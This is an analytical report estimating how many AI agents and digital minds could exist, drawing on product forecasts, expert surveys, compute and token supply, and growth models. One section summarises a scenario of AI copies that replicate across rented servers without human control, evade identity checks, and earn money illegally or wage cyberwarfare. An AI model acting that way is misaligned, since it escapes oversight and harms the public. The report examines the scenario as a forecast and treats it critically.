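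| Virtual employees | 0 | 1.26 billion | 9.94 billion |
| All sixteen products | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion |

Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The first claim fits the mean estimate for 2030 (265 million) much better than the median (4.8 million), which reaches 253 million in 2035. The upper estimate for 2030 is 2.26 billion, about 470 times the median, and Shiller says a 95 per cent interval would span several orders of magnitude.

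### Why assistants lead the median and workers raise the mean

The median has half of the possibilities above it and half below. The mean is the average, so a small chance of an enormous number can raise it a great deal. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody uses virtual employees with minds and a 20 per cent chance that companies use 6.3 billion of them. The median is then zero and the mean is 1.26 billion, as in the table.

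Shiller's median estimate of the number of virtual employees is zero for every year to 2050. AI could still do office work without them. Companies may prefer to have one program design a product, another write the code and a third test it, with nothing resembling a person involved. Companies also have reasons not to sell workers that look too much like slaves. But if person-like workers turn out to be useful, there is no obvious limit on how many a company could employ.

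Virtual assistants and friends are a safer prediction because they need no new robotics, and today's language models can already do much of the job. Their numbers can't greatly exceed the human population, though, because each one needs a person who wants it. Assistants alone make up about 60 per cent of the median total for 2050.

That share depends on how one interprets an apparent mistake in Shiller's published figures, which are identical for guides and assistants in every year. Adding both medians of 808 million would give over 1.6 billion, more than the median total for all products, so the totals add up only if that figure is counted once. It probably belongs to assistants, which Shiller names among the leading products at the median.

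Shiller identifies simulants and replacements for white-collar workers as the main contributors to the expected total of 12.1 billion. Simulants could account for as many as 3.8 billion, because the products other than simulants and guides add up to 8.3 billion. Virtual employees and researchers together average 2.1 billion, fewer than the characters in games and role-play. But they contribute more than those characters once Shiller weights each product by its hours and mindedness, because a virtual employee works around the clock and a game character may exist for only an evening.

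The median total is also probably too low, because Shiller adds up the medians of the separate products instead of finding the median of their sum. If four products each had a 30 per cent chance of reaching a billion and otherwise stayed at zero, all four medians would be zero. But if their chances were independent, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, so the median of the sum would be at least a billion. Adding up the 97.5th percentiles probably gives too high a total, because it assumes that every product does extremely well at once.

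### Could the chips supply that many?

Shiller checks the product forecasts with a separate calculation that doesn't depend on customers. It uses several scenarios for the world's AI chips. In the moderate scenario, computing power per dollar doubles three times in eight years and once more in the following five. Chip production grows tenfold by 2032, to about a trillion dollars a year, and by 2050 the world's chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP per second.

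Shiller then assumes that 0.01 per cent of this computing power runs digital minds, and that each mind needs about as much as Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. A more optimistic version assumes that chips improve faster and that the share is 0.1 per cent.

| Year | Median from products | Upper estimate from products | Room on chips, moderate | Room on chips, optimistic |
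|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

Even the moderate scenario would provide enough computing power every year for more digital minds than the median forecast, so Shiller thinks that interest, comfort and need will limit their number before computing power does. Shiller doesn't expect electricity to be the first limit either, because one per cent of the world's supply would cost less than $100 billion a year and chips are becoming about 40 per cent more energy-efficient annually.

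The weak point is the choice of Llama 2 7B. The moderate figures imply that each mind needs only about 1.4 trillion FLOP per second. If a digital mind needed 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, the same chips could run about 3.3 million minds in 2050 instead of 2.3 billion. Running 1.34 billion of these more demanding minds nonstop would take 4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while Shiller considers 0.001 to 0.1 per cent the most plausible share.

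But few digital minds would run nonstop. If all 1.34 billion were active for six hours a week, like Shiller's virtual friends, they would need about 0.15 per cent. Shiller's conclusion therefore only just holds under the more demanding assumption, provided most digital minds are companions and assistants that run only when someone talks to them.

### What experts expect after the first digital mind

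In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people for forecasts in February and March 2025. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

In the survey, a digital mind was a system with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare (the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally) at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

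| Humans matched | Median time after the first digital mind | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. Respondents could also answer "never", which Caviola and Saad coded as 10,000 years when they calculated the medians.

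The main argument for fast growth, which resembles Karnofsky's, is that the computers that trained the first digital mind could then run many copies of it, much as ChatGPT's developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Respondents also mentioned that digital minds might want to replicate, and that people might want to create large happy populations for ethical reasons. Against fast growth, they said that there may be little demand for such minds, that governments could restrict them, and that developers might stop once they realised what they had made.

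One respondent calculated how much computing power a trillion minds would need. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, they would need 10^27 FLOP per second in total. That is about 30 times the world's total computing power in 2050 under Shiller's moderate scenario, though within reach under the most optimistic one. The respondent expected better algorithms to close much of the gap.

If the first digital mind appeared in 2040, the median survey answers imply that digital minds would have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans in 2045. Shiller's median for that year is 874 million digital minds. The two figures are close mostly by coincidence, because Shiller's count consists largely of assistants that may feel nothing, while the survey's total could come from far fewer than a billion individuals. A thousand minds, each with a million times the human capacity, would be enough, although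 most respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first decade.

The forecasts differ more clearly for 2050, when the survey's median would reach a trillion and Shiller's upper estimate is 91 billion. Shiller ties most products to human customers, but the survey respondents could also consider minds that multiply for other reasons.

The survey is better evidence about what might follow a first digital mind than about how many there will be. Its growth forecasts assume that the first one exists by 2040, which at least half of the respondents considered less likely than not. The median respondent gave it a 40 per cent chance. The assumption also favours fast growth, because an early arrival would suggest that digital minds are easy to make. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and warn that their sample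 probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

### Industry forecasts

Technology companies and their advisers have published much larger numbers. The research firm Gartner, which sells advice to companies that buy technology, forecasts over 10 billion agents by 2030. Huawei, which sells the networks and chips that agents would use, forecasts 900 billion by 2035, or about 100 for every person. If both forecasts are right and count the same kind of agent, the number would have to grow about 90-fold in five years.

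These totals could describe very different amounts of activity, depending on how long each agent runs. If each of Huawei's 900 billion agents ran for one minute a day, about 625 million would be running at once on average. If they all ran nonstop, they would need nearly 500 times the capacity of the hardware shipped through 2027, even with an efficient open model. If Gartner's 10 billion agents each ran for one minute a day, about 7 million would be running at once on average, fewer than OpenAI's chips alone could probably support in 2025.

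The bank Citi has forecast the number of AI robots. Its figures aren't comparable with forecasts of AI agents, because most agents are software, and the number of robots depends on motors, batteries and factories as well as chips. Shiller expects robots to be a relatively small part of the digital population.

Nvidia plans for about 100 agents per employee. It sells the chips those agents would run on, so it has an interest in making such a ratio seem normal. Still, a company's plan for its own workforce is easier to check than a world total, and current use at Meta suggests that the ratio isn't absurd. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. The models read most of these tokens rather than writing them, but if one in 26 was output, each employee's agents wrote about a million tokens a day.

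At human thinking speed, 1.4 agents running nonstop would write about a million tokens a day, as would 100 agents each active for 20 minutes a day. Meta may therefore already use as much AI per employee as Nvidia's ratio requires, if most of Nvidia's agents are idle most of the time.

In early 2025 the software company Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, aimed for a billion agents within a year. If that meant a billion agents running at once at human thinking speed, Salesforce missed its target by a wide margin. Running that many agents on a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would have taken between about 17 and 56 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, depending on how much text each request included. OpenAI, which had far more users than Salesforce, had 10 to 15 per cent of those chips.

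A target of a billion registered agents would have been much easier to meet, because a customer could create thousands of accounts without giving them any work. Scoring the target fairly requires a count of accounts in use, because the number of contracts sold would not show whether the target was met. Forecasters could avoid this problem by stating in advance how active an agent must be to count.

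### What existing counts measure

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. Counting running agents avoids the ambiguity of counting registered accounts. But the figure covers only one platform and excludes the agents that Anthropic's customers run. It also can't be multiplied by the number of companies in the world to estimate a global total, because Anthropic builds agents and has strong reasons to use them heavily.

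On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one person can register many agents, so registrations can far exceed both the number of owners and the number of active agents. A high ratio of agents to owners is good evidence that agents are easy to register, but it is of little use for studying a population of independent agents without data on how often each agent posts and how much its owner directs what it writes.

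Surveys of companies count firms that use agents, so a firm with one agent counts the same as a firm with ten thousand. They can show how widely agents have spread but not how many there are. Automated web traffic is an even less direct measure of the number of agents. Search-engine crawlers and simple scripts generate requests without any language model, and a single agent can visit hundreds of pages for one task. Agents could also multiply without much effect on web traffic if they worked mainly on companies' private files.

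The number of tokens that models process is probably the best available measure of total use. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Google recently claimed 1.2 billion a second across its platforms. Both figures probably include input and output tokens.

If models read eight tokens for every one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for general use, the world total includes about 560 million output tokens a second, enough to run about 66 million agents at human thinking speed. At 25 tokens read per token written, which is more typical of coding agents, the number falls to about 23 million.

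The amount of AI text people already use is equivalent to tens of millions of agents working nonstop, not billions. This figure gives a sense of scale but is not a count of actual agents, since much of the text is search summaries and chat replies, and many models write faster than a person thinks.

Epoch AI also estimates how much AI output software engineers alone might use. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 per cent of developers in a mid-2025 survey used AI every day. If all daily users consumed as much as Meta employees, they would need 200 million output tokens a second, equivalent to 24 million agents working at human thinking speed. If they each spent $300 a day, reportedly the limit for some Apple engineers, they would need 4 billion tokens a second, or almost 500 million agents. The higher figure assumes that every daily user spends up to a limit set by one rich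 company, so it is better seen as a ceiling on engineers' current use than as an estimate of demand.

### Will computing power hold the numbers down?

Shiller's view that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit seems to conflict with evidence that Epoch AI published in May 2026. For a model of fixed size, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If both trends continued, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year.

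How soon demand overtakes supply depends on how long the requests are. Epoch AI's supply figures cover Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

| Text read per request | Output tokens a second the chips could supply | Time until demand overtakes supply |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1.5 to 4.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 5 months to 3.2 years |
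| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | already, or within a year |

These times are calculated from the growth rates above and a demand from software engineers of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Including the other 60 per cent of the world's chips would delay each crossing by less than a year. Agents that keep a lot of text in context would reach the limit first. There are already signs of strain. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times.

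The tenfold growth in demand is less certain than the growth in supply. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tokens comes from large models rather than small ones that write search summaries. Prices have fallen, which encourages use, and small models keep getting better at jobs that used to need large ones. Tenfold growth in tokens could therefore mean much slower growth in demand for a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

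The supply of computing power has also grown faster than Shiller assumed. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, in 2028 it will pass Shiller's moderate figure for 2030.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Shiller counts digital minds and Epoch AI counts tokens used for any purpose. If all 1.34 billion minds in Shiller's median forecast for 2050 were active for six hours a week, about 48 million would be running at once on average. At human thinking speed, they would write 400 million tokens a second. The GB200s and GB300s that existed at the end of 2025 could have supplied that, even with the longest requests in the table. Shiller is probably right that people's interest will limit the number of companions and assistants before the supply of chips does.

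AI workers would need far more computing power. Shiller's mean forecast for 2050 includes 1.26 billion virtual employees who work around the clock and 862 million researchers who each go through ten subjective years in a calendar year. Together they would do as much thinking as 9.9 billion agents running nonstop at human speed and generate 83 billion tokens a second, which is between 4 and 166 times what the same chips could supply.

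At current growth rates, supply would meet even this demand in one to four years if the chips were used for nothing else. But if each AI worker needed as much computation as a human brain, these workers would use 30 per cent of the world's computing power in 2050 under Shiller's moderate scenario. The long-run limit therefore depends more on how much computation a capable AI worker needs than on the present shortage.

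Over the next few years, a shortage would mainly raise prices. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to the most valuable work, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller and cheaper ones. Companies with profitable coding agents could outbid people who want a virtual friend, but most of those people would probably still get one that runs on a smaller model.

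## How fast the number of agents could grow

An estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run goes out of date quickly, because the industry keeps buying more chips and better ones. Growth in that number has three parts:

growth in agents = growth in computing power × growth in agents served per unit of computing power ÷ growth in the hardware each agent demands

The second part is the number of agents each chip can run at a fixed workload, meaning the same model and the same amount of text. It rises when chips get more memory or when engineers find better ways to share a chip between agents. The third part is the hardware each agent needs, which offsets growth in the other two if agents use larger models, keep more text in context or reason for longer. If the first two parts multiplied capacity by 4.6 in a year and each agent came to need twice as much hardware, the number of agents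 would grow only 2.3-fold.

### Capacity for agents against raw computing power

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) measures the first two parts together for all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their peak computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. This gain comes from hardware alone, since Li's index excludes improvements in software.

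Li estimates the growth at between 4.2-fold and 5.1-fold, with 90 per cent probability. That range reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type manufacturers shipped, but not possible errors in the index's estimates of how well those chips perform in practice.

The 4.6-fold rate is unlikely to last. According to iXBT, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If each year's additions keep growing 3.3-fold, growth in total capacity will slow to about 3.6-fold in the following year and 3.4-fold in the year after that. The year Li covers also included much of Nvidia's move from the H200 to the GB300, which multiplied capacity per chip by eight. The next move, to the Vera Rubin VR200, multiplies it by only about 2.2.

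Estimates of growth in raw computing power vary with the period and with whether they measure the total or new sales. Epoch AI finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total should gradually slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

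Epoch AI estimates that memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold. For now, agents with long contexts benefit most from the faster growth in bandwidth. But once bandwidth is plentiful, computing power becomes the bottleneck, and the number of agents can grow only at the slower rate.

### The falling cost of the same ability

Developers also find ways to get the same ability from smaller models and fewer tokens. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured how much these and all other improvements, including better chips, had lowered the cost of AI. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

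Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. An OpenAI model from early 2025 answered about 81 per cent of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

Each year, a company with a fixed budget could in principle run 13 times as many agents of the same ability as the year before. But multiplying this by Li's 4.6 would be wrong, because better chips are part of the reason costs fell. Prices also include profit. Costs fell by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reached a score, but by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes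 from shrinking profits, which doesn't free any hardware for more agents.

Users also get these savings only if they keep switching to the cheapest model that can do the job, and many prefer a better one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. The number of agents could therefore grow very quickly if people were content with today's abilities, but far more slowly if they always wanted the best available.

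### When agents could outnumber people

The hardware shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models. The number of years until capacity passes the human population, about 8.2 billion, is

ln(8.2 billion ÷ starting number) ÷ ln(growth per year)

At 4.6-fold growth a year, 171 million would reach 8.2 billion, a 48-fold increase, in about 2.5 years (ln 48 ÷ ln 4.6). The table gives the time for other rates.

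| Growth per year | What has grown at this rate | Starting from 171 million | Starting from 33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | Capacity for agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 3.4-fold | Tokens the world's chips can produce with a fixed model | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 2.6-fold | Peak computing power, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power sold each quarter since 2024 | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |

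Counting from the end of 2027, capacity would pass 8.2 billion agents between mid-2030 and early 2034. With an efficient open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, capacity would start at 1.9 billion agents and pass 8.2 billion in 1 to 1.6 years.

These dates illustrate what the growth rates imply and are not a forecast. They mark when the hardware could run that many agents, but people may not want that many. The fastest rate is based on an index of throughput, which is how much agent work chips can do in a given time, and an operator can use extra throughput to run agents faster instead of running more of them. That rate also comes from a single year with an exceptional new generation of chips.

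The calculation is most sensitive to the assumption that each agent will keep needing the same amount of hardware. If each agent's needs doubled every year, annual growth would fall from 4.6-fold to 2.3-fold, and capacity would take 4.6 to 6.6 years to pass the human population. If needs tripled every year, it would take 9 to 13 years. At the slower hardware growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would take 15 to 21 years even if needs only doubled.

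### Copying workers until wages fall

Assuming a constant growth rate leaves out the possibility that agents themselves speed up growth. In the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson works out what would happen if companies could copy workers as easily as files. Hanson's workers are brain emulations, or "ems", which are software models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would.

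An em can do a person's job, and anyone with a copy of its file and a computer can make another. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making one more. The new copies compete for work and push wages down, until

wage = cost of the hardware, energy and cooling that one em needs

This condition determines the size of the population. In a standard textbook model where labour receives two thirds of national income and the supply of everything else is fixed, wages are inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers. Halving the cost of running an em would then allow eight times as many ems. The population could grow further if factories and power stations multiplied too. Hanson expects an em economy to double about every month because factories could produce nearly everything it needs, including its workers.

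Wages would fall to the running cost only if ems could be copied freely. Not every em would have to accept a low wage, because copies of the few who did could fill all the jobs. A law that limited copying would prevent this if governments could enforce it everywhere. A monopoly would also prevent it. A company that owned the only good worker would stop making copies well before wages fell to the running cost, because each new copy would lower what the others earned.

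Today's agents only partly fit Hanson's model. Anyone can copy a model with open weights, but a few companies control the frontier models and decide how many copies to sell. Agents also can't yet do most complete jobs, so as their number grows, they run out of suitable tasks long before they replace the workforce.

### More copies and better ones

A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one. Epoch AI uses this to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the computing power yields more than twice the output.

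The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much. The second is that developers can trade training for inference: if they train a model with *x* times as much computation, it needs *x^c* times less computation to do the same work. A model with training computation *T* and inference computation *I* then produces

output = constant × *I* × *T^c*

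Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both *T* and *I* would then quadruple output. If each copy takes the same compute to run, the number of copies would only double, and each would do twice as much work. Increasing returns therefore raise the number of digital workers faster than the number of copies.

Growth accelerates if the output includes more chips. Epoch AI's simplest model has AIs that make chips and put all of them back to work, with a share *q* for training and the rest for inference. The stock of chips *K* and the training computation *T* then grow according to

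d*K*/d*t* = (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T^c* and d*T*/d*t* = *q* × *K*

The growth rate of *K* is (1 − *q*) × *T^c*, which rises as training accumulates. With *c* = 1, half the chips used for training, and *K* and *T* both starting at 1, the number of chips doubles after 1.05 units of time, again after another 0.65, and a third time after another 0.43. The equations give an infinite number of chips after 3.14 units, so they must stop describing any real economy before then.

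Epoch AI points out limits to these increasing returns. Developers can trade training for inference over only a few orders of magnitude, although increasing returns can continue beyond that if both grow together. Eventually, more training stops improving the work, and no model could produce an original token with less than about one FLOP. The growth model also assumes that chips never wear out and that AIs can run all of chip production. The accelerating growth depends on the second assumption, because without it AI companies have to wait for human-run factories, however good their models become.

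### AI researchers who improve their own software

Research on software could create faster feedback, because better programs can run on existing chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. It expects that soon after such systems exist, the available chips could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. These AI researchers would find more efficient software, which would let the same chips run even more of them.

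Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A standard equation from growth economics describes the contest between these two forces:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*A* is the quality of the software, and *R* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, while β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

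If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 1.5 instead, the AI researchers still make progress, but each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before.

Economists can use past data to estimate which case applies. When research effort grows steadily, the equation predicts that software quality grows λ/β times as fast as effort. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, that is therefore evidence for acceleration, provided the same relationship holds after AIs take over the research.

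Cunningham and others found in a September 2026 paper that current feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Such feedback can still speed up research. If each improvement in AI led to another half as large, a first gain of 10 per cent would bring another 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of about 20 per cent. The process would then die out unless people kept adding new ideas or chips. The finding counts strongly against extrapolating runaway progress from today's systems, but feedback could strengthen as AIs take on more of the research.

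The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support, and that the best-known defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't overcome the reasons for doubt. Those assumptions matter so much because a modest change in the equation's β turns acceleration into a slowdown.

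Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Software that doubled the number of researchers would leave each with half as much computing power for experiments, unless it also reduced the amount each experiment needed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion but concludes there is a good chance it wouldn't slow one down until its late stages. Forethought expresses less confidence in this analysis's methods and conclusions.

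### Dividing research among a million workers

Another weakness of the research equation is that it assumes doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred million. The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026). A second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds nothing to the world's knowledge, whereas a second factory that makes the same car still doubles the number of cars.

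Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably in several rounds. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes. If one twentieth of a project has to be done in sequence, any number of extra workers can make it at most 20 times faster.

AI research has two such bottlenecks. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't make each run arbitrarily short. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, share what they learn and combine their results. They couldn't avoid these bottlenecks by trying everything at once, because even storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion weights would take a structure so large that light would need far longer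 than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model:

effective research effort = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that researchers can use at once

Better technology raises the ceiling. A good simulator lets engineers test many changes to a factory in parallel, and software that coordinates teams of agents lets a project make use of more of them. The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

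- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it makes no difference, and the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

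New instances of an AI researcher can start with everything their predecessors knew, and they can exchange code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, but current copies are much less varied.

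Faster copies are only a partial answer, because they shorten the thinking between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

Trammell's argument doesn't show that the ceiling is low. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of using them has, and he says hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period. Researchers could then measure the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and test whether better coordination tools raise it.

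A low ceiling would also limit how many AI researchers are worth running. Companies would then use their chips for other work, such as coding and customer service, where a thousand agents can do a thousand separate jobs.

### Electricity, memory and money

Physical limits apply to agents of every kind. The AI chips sold by January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt each.

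Nvidia's benchmark figures allow a rough estimate of the power 8.2 billion agents would need. Wccftech reported that a system of GB300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro served 61,400 agents per megawatt, so 8.2 billion would need about 134 gigawatts. The older H200 served only 2,600 per megawatt, so the same number would need over 3,100 gigawatts, close to all the electricity the world now generates. A single improvement in hardware can therefore matter more than decades of building power stations. However, Nvidia chose the test, and the H200 was poorly suited to it.

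With frontier models, the same hardware runs 11 to 58 times fewer agents, which raises the power requirement to between about 1,500 and 7,700 gigawatts. Even if chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, as Shiller expects, the fastest crossing in the table, in mid-2030, would take around 640 gigawatts, more than 60 times what AI chips needed at the start of 2026. That date is therefore very unlikely unless frontier models also come to need much less computation.

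The supply of high-bandwidth memory is a nearer-term limit on the number of agents, because new memory factories take years to build. Better software can reduce the memory each agent needs, but longer contexts will use up some of the savings.

Spending can't keep rising at its recent pace for long either. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If computing power per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, as in Shiller's moderate scenario, spending would have to nearly double each year for sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, investment would reach about 10 per cent of present GDP in early 2029 and over 70 per cent in early 2032.

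The comparison is rough because it applies growth in world sales to US investment. At the slower rates in the table, the number of agents doesn't reach 8.2 billion until 2032 or later. The comparison suggests that those rates can last that long only if chips get cheaper much faster or AI enlarges the whole economy, as the increasing-returns model predicts.

### Copies that spread without customers

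So far, every added agent has needed someone willing to run it. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems copy themselves across rented computers without human control. It starts in mid-2026, when a developer releases the weights of a model capable enough to do this. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with money and instructions to multiply.

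| Date in the scenario | Self-spreading copies |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | about 100,000 |
| Early 2027 | about 1 million |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million |

About 70 per cent of the copies in November 2026 exist to earn money, 20 per cent to wage cyberwarfare, 7 per cent to pursue miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent to cause destruction. The money-earning copies are the largest group because they start with more resources and can spend their earnings on more computing power. The growth to a million also depends on the leak of a stronger model, which replaces most of the earlier copies.

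Such a population grows only if it can pay for new copies faster than governments and hosting companies shut down existing ones. Ånestrand assumes that the copies can earn enough, legally or illegally, that they can get past identity checks, and that governments won't shut down most data centres to stop them. If an average copy earned less than its server rent, the population would shrink once its starting money ran out. Competition makes this more likely, since customers could buy the same work from ordinary AI companies, whose agents don't have to hide.

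Ånestrand also expects the number of copies to level off, because they compete with paying customers for existing chips. Even 1.7 million copies would take up only 1 to 5 per cent of the frontier capacity shipped through 2027, so they could create a serious security problem while adding little to the total number of agents.

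## Whether being human is evidence against a future of mostly AI minds

At some growth rates, AI agents could outnumber living people within a decade or two, and over later centuries the total number of agents ever created could far exceed the number of people who have ever lived. If these agents are also observers, meaning that they have experiences, then almost every observer in history would be an AI, and humans would be a tiny minority near the beginning. A person who expects such a future should be surprised to be human, and one way to remove the surprise is to doubt that the future will be like that.

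Philosophers call this kind of inference from one's own existence anthropic reasoning. It requires a rule for updating beliefs on evidence and a rule for assigning a probability to being one observer rather than another.

### Updating by odds

Odds of 3 to 1 mean that one hypothesis is three times as probable as its rival. New evidence changes the odds according to Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on one hypothesis ÷ its probability on the other)

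*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 1996) illustrates the rule with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. A player draws a ball from one urn, without knowing which, and gets number 7. The chance of that is one in ten with the ten-ball urn and one in a million with the million-ball urn, so even odds become 100,000 to 1 in favour of the ten-ball urn.

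Drawing number 7 is evidence for the small urn because it is 100,000 times more probable with that urn than with the large one. Its improbability with the large urn isn't enough by itself, since every ball in that urn is an improbable draw. The player could also have drawn a number above ten, which would have ruled out the small urn.

### Treating oneself as a random observer

The other rule is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Under SSA, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the actual observers in their reference class, the group they could, for the sake of argument, have been drawn from.

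Bostrom's simplest case is a world of 100 prisoners in separate cells, where 90 cells are blue on the outside and 10 are red. A prisoner who knows this but can't see the outside of her own cell should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue. If all the prisoners share any other level of confidence, a bookmaker can offer them bets on which they are certain to lose money as a group. The answer is the same even if nobody shuffled the prisoners and they have been in their cells since birth.

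The members of a reference class don't have to live at the same time. In an example by the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them in a later one. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald did so, 5,000 would win and three would lose.

Scientists may already depend on something like SSA. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 kelvin. If it were 3.1, a vast universe would still contain a few deluded or oddly placed observers who measured 2.7, so the fact that somebody measured 2.7 doesn't rule out 3.1. In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of the same book, Bostrom argues that astronomers can reject 3.1 only by reasoning as if they were random observers, who would be very unlikely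 to measure 2.7 if the true temperature were 3.1.

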